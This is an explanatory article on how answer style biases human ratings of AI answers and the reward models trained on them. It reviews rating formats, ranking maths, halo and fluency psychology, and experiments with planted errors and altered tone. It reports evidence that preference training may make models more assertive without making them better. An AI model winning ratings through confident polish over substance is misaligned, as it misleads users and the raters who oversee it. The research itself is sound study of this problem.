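# Style bias in human ratings of AI answers: when polish outweighs reasoning

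## How people rate AI answers, and when a taste for style is a bias

Human ratings of AI answers show style bias when an answer's style changes how raters judge its quality in a way their task does not justify. People who compare or score the output of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are usually asked to reward correct and well-reasoned answers. But length, a confident tone, tidy formatting and fluent prose can also affect their ratings. This matters because developers use the ratings to train and rank models.

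Wu and Aji (2023) illustrate the problem in *Style Over Substance* with two answers to a question about how best to deal with stress. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write both, telling it to make major factual errors in one and to write like an intermediate learner of English in the other, and checked the results by hand. The first answer gives absurd advice in faultless English, recommending ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, the seminars of a Dr. Monty Farquhar, and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The second gives sound advice in broken English. It begins "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly, practicing a meditation" and goes on to suggest plenty of sleep, healthy food, talking to other people, and less caffeine, alcohol and nicotine.

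Their raters saw a question with two such answers side by side and picked the better one or declared a tie. The interface hid which "model" had produced which answer and blocked any verdict for the first 20 seconds, to make people read. With a single overall verdict like this, called a holistic score, each rater decides how much an invented fact counts against an answer compared with a mangled sentence.

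### Choices, scores and the people who give them

The most common format is pairwise choice, in which a rater picks one of two answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that this format is practical for their public website, where anyone can type a question and vote between two anonymous models. Holding so many different voters to one grading standard is hard, and comparing two answers is easier than giving each an absolute score. Voters who cannot decide can press "tie" or "both are bad".

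Some projects also record how strong the preference is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker Nvidia. Raters chose from six grades, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, or a seventh option if neither answer was valid. Each rater also wrote a sentence or two to justify the choice. Raters could search the web to check facts but could not use an LLM.

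The other format is a numerical score. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked people to rate answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. These raters also saw two answers at a time, so the formats overlap somewhat. *JudgmentBench* (2026) found that comparing answers recovered deliberately built-in differences in quality better, and in less time, than scoring them against experts' written criteria. This held for both more and less experienced raters.

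The term "human rater" covers very different people. Wu and Aji recruited 377 crowd raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who were paid non-specialists in the United States with a long record of approved work. They also recruited 20 "experts", defined as people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, who did not need to know about the subjects of the questions. For specialist questions, Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science and mathematics, and work experience for software. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries or regions took part. The raters in *MedArena* (2026) are clinicians comparing answers to medical questions. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, the raters are whoever chooses to take part, and its *FAQ* mentions enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users".

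### Training a reward model

Developers rarely have enough raters to judge every answer a model produces in training, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. It takes a question and an answer and returns a number that estimates how highly people would rate the answer.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the procedure that made the method famous. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked outputs from the resulting model, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which output the contractors would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. The contractors preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion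 parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values at large.

Those models are no longer current, but developers still collect human ratings. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often check the answer, so developers can reward a correct result directly. Wang and colleagues point out that no such check exists for tasks such as writing an engaging story, where readers' judgment is the only evidence to train on. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it still engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks.

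### Turning votes into a ranking

The other use is the leaderboard. Simply counting wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents, so leaderboards borrow methods from chess and sport. In the Elo system each player, here each model, has a rating R. For a contest between A and B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Only the gap between the ratings matters. *GenAI Arena* (2024), a voting platform for generative models, works through the case of a model rated 1200 against one rated 1100: the exponent is −100/400, and the expected score comes to about 0.64. A lead of 100 points therefore means winning roughly 64 votes in 100, if there are no ties. Equal ratings give 0.5.

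After each contest, the ratings move by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant that sets the step size. Wu and Aji used a K of 32, and *MedArena* used 4. An upset moves the ratings far more than an expected win does. The final ratings depend on the order of the contests, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times with the order shuffled.

The Bradley-Terry model avoids this by fitting all the votes at once. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Each model has a strength x, and the probability that A beats B is

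P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x_A − x_B))

The Bradley-Terry curve is the same as Elo's on a different scale. Multiplying an Elo rating by ln(10)/400 gives a Bradley-Terry strength, so 100 Elo points correspond to a difference of about 0.58, which again gives the stronger model a 0.64 chance of winning. The estimation differs, because Bradley-Terry finds the set of strengths that makes the whole record of votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues replaced Elo with it for that reason, and Arena still uses it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists conditions the method depends on, including an unbiased sample of contests and enough contests to link every model to every other, directly or through other models.

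Over all 40 of Wu and Aji's questions, the crowd raters' votes produced similar ratings for the two kinds of answer in the stress example, 1025 for fluent answers with several major factual errors and 1015 for correct answers with bad grammar. From that gap, the formula predicts a score of about 0.51 for the fluent answer, which is almost even. The experts' ratings were 892 and 1108, which predict a score of about 0.78 for the correct but ungrammatical answer, though these ratings are based on only 200 comparisons across all twelve kinds of answer in the study.

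Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry equation too, with the predicted rewards of two answers in place of the strengths of two models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) contrasts this use with leaderboards, where each model is compared with many others. Chatbot Arena had about 8,000 votes per model by January 2024, but in reward modelling each answer to a question is typically compared with only one other answer, once. The reward model therefore has to generalise from features of the text, and if polished answers win more often, polish is one of the features it can learn.

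The basic equation has no term for the reason behind a vote, so a win on grammar counts as much as a win on facts. Operators can add measured features such as length to the calculation, as Arena does with its style control.

The same vote can serve both purposes. According to Arena's *How It Works*, visitors' votes shape the public leaderboards, and the company shares some of the feedback with model developers.

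### When style may rightly count

Style is how an answer is written: its length, formatting, tone, grammar and word choice. Substance is what the answer claims and how well it supports those claims, including its correctness and the depth and soundness of its reasoning. Polish is the part of style that makes an answer look careful and competent, such as fluent prose, a confident tone, tidy structure and ample length. The Floga answer has polish but very little substance.

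A preference for good style is often reasonable. Numbered steps make a repair guide easier to follow, and a clear explanation helps a learner more than a muddled one with the same content. Sometimes judging style is part of the rater's job. Wang and colleagues, for example, told raters of computer code to consider whether it had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed established coding styles.

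A preference for the more polished answer is less clearly a bias when the two answers are equally good in substance. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's voting site for chatbots, warns that answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that use more emojis, may win even when the quality of the information is similar, and that this effect is hard to separate from what users want. Whether the preference counts as a bias depends on what the rater was asked. Arena asks voters which answer "best fits your needs", and someone who enjoys a friendly tone can truthfully choose the friendlier answer. If Arena asked which answer is more accurate, the honest vote would be a tie.

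These tie-breaks can add up. Suppose two models match each other in substance on every question, and voters who break the tie by style choose the more polished one 64 times in 100. The polished model ends up 100 rating points ahead. Although no voter did anything wrong, that lead is a fair measure of popularity and would mislead anyone who read it as a measure of reasoning.

A taste for style is clearly a bias when style hides an error or outweighs it. A confident tone may keep a rater from noticing that a claim is false, or the rater may notice and prefer the answer anyway because it reads so well. Either way, the rater ranks a worse answer above a better one for reasons unrelated to what they were supposed to judge. It is also a bias to prefer a shallow argument to a deeper one because it is better presented, though shallowness is harder to prove than a factual error.

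Published definitions do not always distinguish these situations. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), on the biases of language models that stand in for human raters, defines length bias as favouring longer answers "despite comparable or lower task-related quality", which covers both a harmless tie-break and a real misjudgment. Its definition of assertiveness bias, favouring confident statements over hedged ones, does not mention quality. But hedging can be a fault. For example, raters are right to prefer an answer that says water boils at 100 °C at sea level over one that is unsure.

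Length is the most troublesome feature because it is hard to classify as style or substance. Wu and Aji's crowd raters put 100-word answers with one minor error (1074) well above correct answers of 50 words (970). The minor errors were mainly invented names and wrong numbers, and a longer answer has room for more advice. A rater who accepts one invented name in exchange for twice the text may be choosing badly, but the choice is not obviously irrational, so this result is weaker evidence of style bias than a preference for Floga would be.

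### Two tests for style bias

Researchers have two basic ways to test whether style has distorted a rating. They can vary the style of an answer while keeping its substance fixed and see whether the rating changes, or they can compare ratings with an independent check of whether the answers are correct.

Varying an answer's style can show whether style affects ratings, but only if the substance stays the same, and often it doesn't. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer in a cautious or an authoritative tone. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers had to exclude the refusals before they could assess the effect of tone. *JudgmentBench* includes a similar test for length. In 300 matched comparisons, its researchers regenerated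 the lower-quality answer to reverse which of the two was longer, then had returning raters judge the new pair. If raters had simply been choosing by length, their choices should reverse too.

Even a clean experiment of this kind shows only that style changed the rating, not whether it should have. *Judging the Judges* (2026) examined this question for LLM judges that preferred answers with markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold type and lists. To test whether the formatting helped readers, the researchers showed 30 of the answer pairs to two annotators, who chose the formatted version in 57% of their 60 verdicts. Four of the five LLM judges exceeded that figure by 17 to 40 percentage points, and the paper counts the excess as bias, "a systematic preference that human readers do not share". With 60 verdicts, 57% is hardly distinguishable from an even split. More importantly,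 the definition cannot be applied to human raters, because it uses human preference as the standard and so could never count that preference as biased.

Human ratings therefore need a check that does not depend on the same people's preferences. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of training on human choices, already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people whose ratings had trained it. Good results would show that the model had learned to please those raters, not that the raters were judging the right thing. Agreement among raters does not help much either. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but they had first discarded outlying ratings and the pairs on which people disagreed strongly. Raters who share a bias toward confident prose will also agree closely with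 one another.

An independent check needs a known answer. Wu and Aji had one because they planted the errors themselves. For most real questions, someone has to work out the answer first, and for arguments about ethics or policy there may be no known answer. Ratings can also be wrong for many reasons besides style. A rater who is hurried and careless, for example, will miss errors in plain and polished answers alike. To attribute the misses to style, researchers have to show that raters miss more errors as polish increases.

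Hosking and colleagues did this by combining the tests. They varied the tone, had crowd raters mark the errors, and carefully marked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowd raters found too few factual errors overall, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The researchers concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. Still, carelessness alone does not easily explain a shortfall that grows with the confidence of the tone.

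## Why a rater might reward polish: theory and traces of how people read

Hosking and colleagues' crowd raters missed more factual errors when an answer sounded confident. Psychologists documented similar lapses long before chatbots existed, mostly in how people judge one another. Their explanations apply to AI answers only by analogy, but they suggest when polish is likely to sway a rater and when it is not.

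### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. He found that people who scored someone on several qualities tended to form a general view of the person as good or inferior and "to color the judgments of the qualities by this general feeling" (quoted on the website citeoriginal). The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives some of Thorndike's figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, scores for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique, though there is little obvious reason for intelligence and physique to be so closely related.

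Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out in *The Halo Effect* that correlations like these cannot prove that one judgment influenced another, since people with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average. To test for such influence, they filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same college teacher, a French-speaking Belgian with a marked accent. In one he was warm and said he enjoyed class discussion, and in the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 psychology students watched one version, then rated how much they would like the teacher and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

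The students who saw the warm version liked the teacher much more (5.48 against 3.18 on an 8-point scale). Most of them also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the cold group found the same features irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, and the cold group overwhelmingly disliked it. The teacher might have smiled more when playing the warm part, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in the two. So what he said had changed how people judged his appearance and mannerisms. The result for his accent is less secure, because silent films can't show whether it stayed the same.

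The students did not notice this effect. Most of those asked said that liking the teacher had not affected their other ratings. Students who had seen the cold version tended to reverse cause and effect, believing that his looks, manner and accent had made them like him less. A rater who sincerely reports choosing an AI answer for its accuracy could be mistaken in the same way.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment closer to rating text, by Landy and Sigall (1974). Male students gave an essay a much higher mark when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. They could have judged the essay on its merits, since they had all of it in front of them. With an AI answer, smooth, orderly prose may create a good overall impression, which then raises the rater's opinion of the reasoning. If so, raters asked to score style and reasoning separately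 may still not judge them separately.

Later tests of the halo from good looks have had mixed results. In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) had 2,748 people rate photographs of 462 individuals, either as taken or after a beauty filter. No rater saw the same individual both ways. The filter raised ratings of attractiveness, intelligence and trustworthiness. But a photograph gives very little evidence of intelligence, so the raters had little besides looks to judge it by. Nisbett and Wilson regard such a guess about something unknown as a weak form of halo. Their own experiment was meant to show the strong form, in which the overall impression changes a judgment that people have enough information to make independently.

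In *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects*, Makin, Taylor and Macpherson (2025) gave raters more information and found no halo effect. They showed 302 psychology students a detailed account of a plagiarism case with a photograph of an attractive or unattractive culprit. The photograph made practically no difference to the students' views on guilt, seriousness or punishment, and the data were seven to eight times more probable without a halo effect than with one. A smaller study of 42 academic psychologists judging dubious research practices also found no halo effect. Makin and colleagues warn that researchers may leave such null results unpublished, which would make the halo effect look stronger and more universal than it is.

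Neither study repeats the experiment with the Belgian teacher, and the null result is only partly reassuring about AI answers. Makin and colleagues' raters no longer had the photograph on screen when they gave their verdicts. They could also have ignored it from the start, whereas someone rating an AI answer cannot read the argument without taking in the prose.

### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in what they see or read. In its account of what drives ratings of AI answers, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites a 2009 review by Alter and Oppenheimer for the view that readable text makes a better impression regardless of its substance. This effect requires only that the text be easy to read, unlike the halo effect, which starts from a favourable overall opinion.

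*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) tested the idea on written text. Oppenheimer took excerpts from six application essays for graduate study in English and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. In a milder version, he replaced every third one. Seventy-one Stanford students each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant, and said how confident they were. On a scale combining the two answers, from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), the original essays averaged 0.67, the milder versions −0.17 and the full versions −2.1. Readers also found the altered essays harder to understand. When Oppenheimer controlled for that difficulty, the correlation between long words and acceptance weakened from −0.24 to −0.14 and was no longer statistically significant.

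A thesaurus chooses words badly, so the altered essays may simply have been worse. Oppenheimer therefore ran the procedure in reverse, using the thesaurus to replace long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones, which should also have damaged the text. The 85 students nevertheless rated the author of the simplified version as more intelligent, at 4.80 against 4.26 on a 7-point scale. In another experiment, 39 students thought more highly of the author of a passage by Descartes when they read the simpler of two translations. Oppenheimer also found that a hard-to-read font lowered opinions of the author's intelligence, even though a font has nothing to do with word choice.

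The results all point in the same direction, but the evidence for each is weak. Although Oppenheimer reports the effect in the essay experiment as statistically significant, the test statistic he gives (F = 2.46, with 2 and 70 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Fluency also explains only some kinds of polish. It predicts that raters will favour clean grammar, simple sentences and probably headings that make an answer easier to navigate. It predicts that impressive vocabulary will not help, even though 86% of 110 Stanford students admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. It does not explain why raters would like longer answers, which take more effort to read.

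People can also correct for fluency, sometimes too much. When Oppenheimer's readers found a text hard to read for an obvious but irrelevant reason, they overcorrected and became biased in the opposite direction. Raters who know that chatbots write smoothly might likewise mark smooth answers down too far, though Oppenheimer's experiment did not test text that was suspiciously easy to read.

### What a rater sees at once and what takes work

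Style may influence ratings because it is the easiest evidence to assess. A rater can see within seconds that an answer about pension rules has clear headings, clean grammar and no hedging. To find out whether the contribution limit it gives is right, the rater has to know the figure already or look it up. Assessing the reasoning takes longer still, because the rater has to keep the premises in mind and check whether the conclusion follows from them.

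In their review *Judging Truth* (2020), Brashier and Marsh describe three kinds of information that people use to decide what to believe. People lean towards accepting a claim because most claims they meet are true. They take feelings such as ease of processing as evidence of truth. They also sometimes compare a claim with what they remember. Only this comparison takes deliberate work, and it can't help a rater who never knew the fact.

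Psychologists have a general framework for such judgments called the lens model, for which Chen and colleagues cite Hammond (1955). A judge cannot observe the quality of interest directly, so must infer it from observable cues, much as a shopper judges a melon by its smell and weight. How good the judgment is depends on how closely each cue goes with the quality and how much weight the judge gives that cue. For an AI answer, the hidden quality might be soundness, and the cues might include length, tone and references. The lens model explains the appeal of length better than fluency does, since a long answer may look more thorough.

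The weight people give a cue can be quite wrong. Oppenheimer mentions a study by Pennebaker and King (1999) in which students who used more long words in their assignments tended to get better exam grades. Long words were a modest sign of ability, yet Oppenheimer's readers treated them as a sign of low ability.

Researchers can estimate the weights statistically from many of a person's judgments and compare them with what that person claims to value. Chen and colleagues note that the two only partly matched in earlier research of this kind. They found something similar when they reanalysed PRISM, a public set of ratings of chatbot answers. Length and formatting were at least as closely linked to the ratings as text-based measures of the qualities participants had been asked about.

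### How much weight style deserves: an illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how the care a rater takes affects the value of style as a cue. Suppose that the quality of answers has a variance of 1, so that one unit of quality is one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Style, on the same scale, has a correlation of 0.6 with quality. The rater also checks the answer. The check gives the true quality plus a random error with variance v, which is unrelated to style and is small if the rater is careful. The estimate of quality with the smallest average squared error is then

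estimate = w_style × style + w_check × check

with the weights

w_style = 0.6v / (0.64 + v)

w_check = 0.64 / (0.64 + v)

The figure 0.64 is 1 − 0.6², the share of the variation in quality that style does not predict.

| Check | v | Weight on style | Weight on check | Average squared error while style predicts quality | Average squared error with the same weights once it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
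| Careful | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Quick | 1 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Cursory | 4 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 1.09 |

It makes sense for a rater to use style as long as style predicts quality. With a quick check, ignoring style would raise the error from 0.39 to 0.50. But using style can still mislead the rater in particular cases. After a quick check, an answer that is one unit worse than its rival will get the same rating on average if its style is about 1.1 units better. The style difference needed is about 4.3 units after a careful check and less than 0.3 after a cursory one.

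Now suppose every model learns to write fluently, so that bad answers are as polished as good ones. Some answers are still longer or more confident than others, but these differences are no longer related to quality. The right weight on style is then zero, and any weight the rater still gives it only adds error. The last column of the table shows the rater's error if they keep the old weight and style varies as much as before. A rater who makes cursory checks has an error of 1.09, which is worse than the error of 1 from giving every answer the average score without reading any of them. If all the answers were equal in style, the old weight would not distort comparisons, because it would add the same amount to each score.

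Whether real raters adjust their weights is an empirical question. Gulati and colleagues found a hint that people can. Differences in attractiveness were much less related to perceived intelligence among their beautified photographs of faces than among the originals.

The illustration optimistically assumes that style doesn't affect how well the rater checks an answer. The halo effect and fluency both suggest that polish could make errors harder to notice, as Hosking and colleagues' results for tone indicate. Style would then influence the rating both as a cue and by making the check less reliable.

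### Following raters as they read

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) offers partial evidence of how thorough the checks are in practice, because it recorded what people read while they compared answers. Its dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs of answers to everyday requests, drawn from a collection that Bai and colleagues described in 2022. Three people judged which answer in each pair was more helpful. The 300 participants, all native English speakers recruited through the research site Prolific, each received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs.

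Participants had to move the mouse over blurred text to reveal the words. The software logged where the mouse went and how long it stayed. To separate reading from stray movements, de Langis and colleagues discarded pauses on a word that lasted less than 160 milliseconds or more than 4 seconds. In earlier work, this kind of mouse tracking agreed closely with eye tracking, which needs special equipment and a visit to a laboratory.

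In 54% of trials, participants went back to text they had already left. They returned to the answer they went on to choose in 38.4% of cases, to the rejected answer in 25.4% and to the original request in 26.1%. Of the participants who re-read anything, 74.0% went back to the chosen answer last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final confirmation before submitting the choice. If that is right, raters do much of their re-reading after they have a favourite, and a rater looking for confirmation is less likely to notice that a polished favourite is wrong. The order of re-reading alone doesn't prove this, because some participants may have returned to an answer while still undecided and chosen it because of what they found.

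Participants also skipped words, rarely near the beginning of an answer but more and more as it went on. They skipped more words in the answers they rejected (21.7 on average) than in those they chose (15.6), although the rejected answers were slightly shorter. De Langis and colleagues conclude that people often make up their minds partway through. By then they have read enough to judge an answer's grammar and tone, but they may not have reached a mistaken conclusion or noticed that a caveat is missing. In terms of the illustration, skipping makes the check noisier and so increases the effect of style.

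Agreement among the participants was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Re-reading was more common among people who agreed with each other, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two answers more and read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. De Langis and colleagues see re-reading as a sign of deliberate review and going back and forth as a sign of indecision. This is plausible, but the two behaviors are hard to separate because going back and forth involves re-reading.

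The amount of text participants read had no detectable effect on whether they agreed. Pairs who agreed had read 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%. De Langis and colleagues take this to indicate that skimming does not necessarily harm rating quality. But two people who stop halfway through the same confident answer may well agree about it and both miss an error at the end.

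PreferRead recorded attention but did not vary the style of the answers or plant errors in them, so it cannot show that polish caused anyone to read less or choose differently. The participants' stated reasons don't help much either, because the menu offered "More Helpful", "More Accurate", "More Concise", "Less Harmful" and "Other", with no option for better writing.

Even a clear trace can be hard to interpret. One participant, comparing answers about how to flavour beef patties, lingered over an odd remark that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, then chose the answer that contained it. The long pause might reflect amusement, confusion or an attempt to work out whether the claim was true. The blurring may also make a tidy layout less influential than it would be on an ordinary screen, because it slows people down and shows them only a small patch of text at a time.

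## Controlled experiments: planted errors and altered tone

Controlled experiments go further than reading traces because researchers alter the answers. They plant errors in fluent text, add grammatical mistakes to sound advice, or have a model give the same answer in a more confident tone, then check whether the ratings change. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models since far surpassed, but they tested the human raters rather than the models.

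### Major errors against bad grammar

Wu and Aji wanted questions that an ordinary reader could judge. They kept 40 questions from a public set of 80, dropping those on mathematics, coding and numerical estimation, which take extra work to check, and those on role-play and creative writing, which depend on taste. For each question, GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer: correct, with one minor factual error, with about three minor errors, with about three major errors, with an advanced language learner's occasional spelling mistakes, and with an intermediate learner's bad grammar. It wrote each kind at about 100 words and at about 50, giving twelve answers per question.

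The crowd raters compared every kind of answer with every other on all 40 questions and in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. Using both orders offset their preference for whichever answer came first. The experts, who tended to prefer the second answer, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji released the study in 2023 and published it at a computational linguistics conference in January 2025.

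These are the Elo ratings for four of the twelve kinds:

| Kind of answer | Crowd raters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but with poor grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

The crowd raters ranked long answers with major errors 55 Elo points above short correct ones, which predicts a score of about 0.58 for the long answers in head-to-head comparisons. The experts ranked the long answers 137 points below the short ones, which predicts a score of about 0.31.

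In the full set of ratings, halving an answer's length lowered its score by 93 points with the crowd raters and 154 with the experts, averaged over the six kinds. Length therefore had a considerable effect on the experts' ratings, although Wu and Aji call them the judges least biased by length, based on the lengths of the answers they chose. But major errors lowered a 100-word answer's score by 270 points with the experts and only 66 with the crowd raters. The crowd raters put the false answer ahead mainly because errors had so little effect on their ratings.

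Some of the preference for length may be legitimate, and Wu and Aji expected it, since the scoring criteria included level of detail. The comparison between answers with major errors and answers with poor grammar avoids this problem because both are about 100 words long. Crowd raters were practically indifferent between the two.

The crowd workers may not have been reading closely. Their ratings for the twelve kinds of answer range from 921 to 1091, a narrower spread than the experts' 832 to 1162. Agreement between the two groups was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08. But low agreement was not limited to the crowd. The experts agreed hardly any better with GPT-4 (0.09) or Anthropic's Claude-1 (0.14), which Wu and Aji also used as judges. The two models agreed moderately with each other (0.51).

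Random clicking would explain the narrow range, because it pulls every rating towards the starting value of 1000, but it would not explain why length mattered more than truth, since it shrinks both gaps alike. Glancing would explain this, because a rater who only glances can see which answer is longer but not that one of them recommends ten cups of coffee a day. The 20-second delay was too short to prevent glancing. Two 100-word answers take about 50 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, and the experts spent roughly two minutes on each comparison. If this explanation is right, the result shows more about how hurried raters judge answers than about how good prose misleads careful readers.

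The experts' figures are imprecise because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. A rating could easily be off by 50 points or more. The 270-point penalty for major errors is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the 137-point gap between the short correct answers and the long false ones is less certain. GPT-4 and Claude-1 ranked those two kinds in the same order as the experts did, which suggests that the errors were detectable from the text alone.

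### A more confident voice

Hosking and colleagues ran two experiments on mistakes that models made on their own, rather than planted errors. In the first, they looked for the types of mistake that lower an overall score. They used 900 texts that summarised news articles, described products for sale or explained how to do something. Four models wrote some of the texts, and the rest were human reference answers. One group of crowd raters scored each text from 1 to 5. A different group marked whether it contained any of ten types of error, such as a refusal to answer, repetition, a factual error, or inconsistency with information in the request.

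The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the score from the errors:

score ≈ b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Here b is the score of a text without errors, each e shows whether a type of error is present, and each w is the number of points that error takes off. They fitted the weights with lasso regression, which penalises large weights and so sets a weight to zero if the error hardly helps to predict the score. Six types of error had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency took off far fewer points. The four types with zero weight, which included harmful content and bad grammar, were too rare for the result to mean much.

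A low weight for factual errors could mean that raters noticed the errors and didn't mind, or that they didn't notice them. The regression can't separate these explanations because crowd raters also marked the errors, and a mark that is often wrong will predict the score poorly whatever raters care about.

The second experiment examined what raters notice. Five models produced 1,500 outputs, either with no special instruction or with a hidden instruction to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use short and simple words, or to use complex language and technical terms. The difference in tone could be large. Asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command model, instructed to be cautious, responded that it knew little about sloe gin and offered to explain ordinary gin instead. Meta's Llama 2, instructed to be authoritative, began, "Ah, sloe gin! A classic, delicious,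 and versatile drink". A separate group of raters confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended, although these raters also tended to find simple language less assertive.

The table shows the share of outputs, excluding refusals, marked as containing a factual error. The crowd raters had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowd raters | Marked by the researchers |
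|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd raters marked factual errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in authoritative ones, but the researchers found errors about twice as often in the authoritative answers. Tone had therefore reversed the raters' view of which answers were more reliable. The raters also found too few inconsistencies with the request, again with the largest shortfall for authoritative answers (2.6% against the researchers' 19.3%).

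The researchers' column covers 300 outputs, or about 60 for each instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is a couple of outputs. The crowd raters' low figures are harder to explain by chance or inattention. In a separate check, raters almost always marked down an answer that belonged to a different question.

Unlike a confident tone, complex language did not hide factual errors. The crowd raters marked these errors about equally often in simple and complex answers, even though the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones. This fits Oppenheimer's finding that long words do little to impress readers. Complex language may have hidden repetition, however, which the researchers marked in 15.2% of the complex answers and the crowd raters in only 3.2%.

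Overall quality scores also correlated with ratings of assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of influence is unclear, because a good answer may seem more assertive. The hidden instructions give better evidence that tone affects quality scores, though the effect is smaller. The authoritative instruction raised scores slightly, and the cautious one produced the worst-rated answers, partly because it led to so many refusals.

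The researchers also compared Llama 2, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, with Command, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. At any level of rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning on human preferences increases assertiveness more than quality. The two models differed in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, so this claim is best treated as a hypothesis.

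### Longer explanations of the same answer

Hosking and colleagues' instructions changed the content of the models' answers as well as their tone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, came closer to isolating style by keeping the answer fixed and varying only the explanation. They took multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and short trivia questions, recorded an answer from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and had the model present it in nine ways. Each version said that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and included a long explanation, a short one or none, leaving only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones.

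Each of 179 participants saw one version of the explanation for each of 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Participants gave higher estimates when the explanation was more confident, and also when it was longer. The evidence for both effects was strong. For long versus short explanations, the Bayes factor was 25, meaning that the data were 25 times more probable if length had an effect than if it had none.

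The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that people give a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the evidence favoured no real difference between the two. Longer explanations therefore made people more confident in both right and wrong answers.

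This matters for the debate over whether length is style or substance, since a long explanation contains more reasons. If people had been sensibly persuaded by good reasons, long explanations should have persuaded them more often when the answer was right than when it was wrong.

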